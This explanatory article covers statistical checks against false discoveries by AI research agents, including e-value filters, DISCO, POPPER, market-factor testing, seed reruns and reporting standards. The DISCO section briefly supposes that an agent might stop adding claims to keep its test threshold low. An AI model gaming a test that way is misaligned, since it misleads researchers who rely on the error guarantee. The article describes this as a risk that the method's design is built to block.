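Suppose an agent makes ten claims about sleep and blood pressure, and the researcher tests them all on the hidden adults with a limit of 10%. The *k*-th claim then needs an e-value of 100/*k*. The table uses the earlier conversion, *e* = 1/(2√*p*).

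| Rank | p-value | e-value | Needed at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 91 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.00007 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.00015 | 41 | 33 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 2 | 17 |

The other four claims have p-values above 0.3. The third claim is the last on the list to meet its threshold, so the filter accepts the first three. The first would have failed if it had been the only strong claim, but it passes because the next two are also strong.

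To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the filter accepts *k* claims. Each false one adds 1/*k* to the false share of the list. Its e-value is at least *K*/(*αk*), so 1/*k* is at most *α*/*K* times its e-value. There are at most *K* false claims and their e-values average at most 1, so the expected false share is at most *α*. The argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters here because all ten use the same people. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works directly on p-values, would accept five of these claims, but its guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence.

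In Madras and colleagues' experiments, the filter lowered average false discovery rates to around the 10% limit. Some methods still exceeded that limit on particular tasks, perhaps because their claims were hard to test properly. The filter also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries.

### How DISCO recovers some of the loss

Part of the loss occurs because the researcher must set *K* before the search. If the researcher in the example had allowed for 20 claims and the agent had made only ten, every required e-value would double and none of the claims would pass. DISCO, a method by Madras and colleagues, instead uses the number of claims actually tested.

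Using that number could introduce a new bias, because an agent that saw promising results might stop adding claims in order to keep *K* low. DISCO therefore restricts what the agent can see. Its main version works as follows:

1. The agent picks a claim to test, either a new one or one that needs more evidence.
2. The system sends a batch of new queries to the target model and calculates a p-value.
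3. It converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by the claim's earlier e-values.
4. It freezes the claim when the product reaches 50, or after three batches.
5. Before the next choice, the agent sees only a rough category for each claim's evidence, not the target model's answers.
6. When the queries run out, the system applies the filter with the actual number of claims, after adjusting the limit for the little that the categories reveal.

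The table shows the average number of true discoveries, meaning findings that held up in the retest.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best common search method, with the filter | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Claim-by-claim testing, with *K* set in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |

At most about 1% of DISCO's findings were false, but it had no real advantage on one task, about when an image generator can draw accurate reflections. A simpler method that accepts any claim with an e-value above 10 also did well, with 7.9 and 5.9 true discoveries and few false ones. But it offers no guarantee for the list as a whole, and it exceeded the limit on false discoveries in simulations where true patterns were rare, as they are for a research agent that tests many unlikely ideas.

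DISCO can multiply its e-values because each batch of queries brings new data. A researcher can easily query an AI model again, but the nap researcher would have to find more people to get new data.

### Testing one claim in several ways

Evidence for a single claim can also come from different datasets. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests a hypothesis through its consequences. One agent, which sees descriptions of the available datasets but not their contents, proposes a test that should find nothing if the hypothesis is false. A second agent runs the test and reports a p-value. The system converts the p-value to an e-value, multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests, and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 10%.

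One example tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first test checked for physical contact between the relevant proteins and gave a p-value of 1, which converts to an e-value of 0.5. The second checked whether the genes are active in the same tissues. Its p-value of 0.0088 converts to an e-value of 5.3, which raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third test produced no result. The fourth, on rare mutations, gave a p-value of 0.00047, or an e-value of about 23, and raised the product to 30.78. That total implies that the third test was also counted as 0.5, so a test that produced no result made the hypothesis harder to accept.

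Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's error rate by shuffling the data to remove any real relationships. In three sets of problems, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Nine biologists who tried one of the sets had similar error rates but took almost ten times as long.

The combining rule works only if each test is relevant and its p-value is valid, and POPPER relies on agents for both. Removing the separate relevance check raised the false-positive rate on one set from 8% to 34%. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model, the rate was 78% even with the check. Current models are much better, but the comparison shows that a sound statistical rule can't make up for badly designed tests.

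### Waiting for new data

In some fields, new data arrive without anyone collecting them. Qu and colleagues use such data to test investment factors, which are rules for ranking shares by their expected returns. An agent submits a factor, and a fixed procedure scores it using only returns from later trading days. Each day, the procedure bets part of the factor's imaginary capital that the factor's ranking will match the next returns. A useless factor has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying its capital by 20. Because the agent can submit up to 2,000 factors, the first one accepted must multiply its capital by 40,000.

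The researchers compared this procedure with three looser rules on ten years of Chinese share prices. Either a simple script or a language model proposed the factors. The table shows how many accepted factors per search turned out weaker than a minimum useful strength the researchers had set beforehand.

| Rule for acceptance | Script proposes | Language model proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outside procedure | 12 | 12 |
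| Significance test repeated every day | 86 | 37 |
| Bar that falls as the factor ages | 105 | 44 |
| No test | 196 | 78 |

The language model made better proposals, but they didn't make up for a bad acceptance rule. These figures somewhat overstate how well the outside procedure worked, because they are based partly on the days that led to each factor's acceptance. When the language model proposed the factors and they were judged on later days alone, the looser rules admitted 2.6 to 4.9 times as many weak factors as the outside procedure. The language model's training data may also cover those years, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to its results.

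Most of the benefit may come from using any valid test. Qu and colleagues also tested each factor just once, after 500 trading days, with a correction for the number of factors. On the smaller of two collections of factors, this test admitted 16 weak factors, close to the 12 admitted by the outside procedure. But on the larger collection, where many factors had small positive effects, it admitted 41, compared with 10 for the outside procedure.

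### Measuring the noise first

Retraining a model with a new seed is much easier than collecting new data. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built an agent that develops programs for steering spacecraft, with checks designed to catch lucky seeds. They first train the starting version with ten seeds to see how much its score varies. When the search ends, they retrain the leading versions with ten new seeds each. They credit an improvement only if a version's new average beats the starting version's by at least two standard deviations and the program stays safe on every seed.

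In a docking task where lower scores are better, the agent's best single result was 0.33. When rerun with new seeds, the version that produced it averaged 0.61, while a rival with a wider network averaged 0.38. The reruns therefore changed which version was recommended. Both were far better than the starting version, which averaged 8.45 with a standard deviation of 1.55.

Two standard deviations is a demanding margin for averages of ten seeds. If both versions were equally noisy, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of only 0.45 standard deviations, so a real but modest gain would usually fail. Applying this standard only at the end seems sensible, since Hu and Tang found that stricter rules during a search didn't improve its result. However, testing on new seeds can't show whether the program suits the particular starting positions used for scoring. Jain and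 Linares ran their agent only once per task, so they don't know how much the search itself varies.

### Trying the test where there is nothing to find

Running a whole procedure on shuffled data can show how often it produces false findings. A variant of this test compares a finding with random alternatives. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) used the variant in *When AI Does Science* to check three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about how cells and tumours respond to radiation.

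The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would show a stronger response in genes controlled by the protein p53. Kosmos had predicted a positive correlation, but across four cell lines it was −0.40, and 76% of random sets of five genes had a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but four cell lines can hardly settle it, because even a perfect ranking in either direction would occur by chance 8% of the time.

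Another hypothesis was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, might predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond. OGT did no better than many random genes, but CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count this as a well-supported discovery. But 0.39% of 10,000 genes is 39, so an agent that searched 10,000 genes in the same data would almost certainly find one like CDO1. The comparison with random genes shows that CDO1 is unusual, but it doesn't correct for how Kosmos found it. Running Kosmos on shuffled data or testing CDO1 in new cells could do that.

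The last hypothesis was that 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. A standard test on 248 patients found a significant effect (p = 0.007), but 37% of random sets of 12 genes had an effect at least as large, perhaps because many genes reflect how fast a tumour grows. However, the 12 genes ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random sets did. The result is therefore ambiguous, and a researcher should choose which measure to use before making the comparison.

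### What strict tests cost

All of these tests reject some true findings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the findings will be used. On the text tasks in Madras and colleagues' study, the agent with a research log reported 7.5 findings on average, of which 4.0 held up. With the filter, it reported 3.2, of which 3.0 held up. Someone who can easily retest every finding might prefer the longer list, while someone who plans to publish the list or act on it should prefer the shorter one. The rejected claims can still serve as leads.

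Waiting can be more expensive. In Qu and colleagues' procedure, the number of days needed is roughly

ln(40,000) × 2*σ*² / *μ*²,

where *μ* is a factor's average daily score and *σ* its standard deviation. With typical noise of 0.12, a factor at the minimum useful strength of 0.015 needs about 1,356 trading days, or more than five years. Accepted factors that proved useful had waited about 500 days, and the resulting portfolio earned less for its risk than one that accepted everything.

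Besides causing delay, the procedure tested whether a factor predicts the next day's returns, and some factors pay only when an investor holds the shares for a month or more. The single test after 500 days was no faster on average, but it led to a better portfolio because it accepted a different mix of factors. A strict test can therefore give reliable answers that aren't much use if it measures the wrong quantity.

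Sometimes researchers can't get new data. A historian can't observe another nineteenth century, and a rare disease may have only a few hundred patients. Shuffling the data still shows how often the agent finds patterns in noise, but it can't reveal bias in how people collected the records. If the researcher also can't hold back any existing data for testing, it is more honest to report the finding as a hypothesis than to lower the standard.

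Other claims have no automatic test, such as an explanation of why naps would lower blood pressure. A researcher could ask another AI model to score the argument, but the score has no known error rate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set a threshold for such scores using human-labelled examples. Its main version limits how often the system rejects a correct run, and the paper notes that the same method can limit how often it accepts an incorrect one. To keep that second rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the researcher needs at least 59 examples known to be wrong. These examples must also resemble the new cases, which is doubtful for a truly original explanation, so experts still have to judge such explanations.

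### What a report should disclose

A reader can't tell which test a finding has passed unless the researcher describes the whole process. Some researchers already describe much of it. Jain and Linares keep a log of every proposal, including invalid ones, failures and decisions to stop. Nusrat and Nusrat published their prompts along with the reports Kosmos produced. Qu and colleagues list which settings they fixed in advance and which they derived from the same data they used for their results.

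For the nap survey, a full disclosure might look like this:

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Runs made | 12 started, 10 finished, 3 reported an effect |
| Runs discarded | 2, because the program crashed before giving a result |
| Agent | Exact model version, settings and tools |
| Prompts | Full instructions, including earlier wordings and their results |
| Access | Which records, websites and earlier reports the agent could read |
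| Search | A log of every analysis in every run |
| Stopping rule | Ten finished runs, decided in advance |
| Choice of claim | Who chose the claim to test, when, and for what reason |
| Held-out test | Every use of the hidden records, with all the results |
| Error rate | The limit set in advance, and results on shuffled data |

If the researcher tested a single claim, fixed beforehand, on held-out data, the number of earlier runs doesn't change the p-value, and the most important thing to report is how often anyone used that data. If there was no such test, the numbers of runs made and discarded matter much more, because without them a reader can't distinguish three positive runs out of ten from three out of 300.
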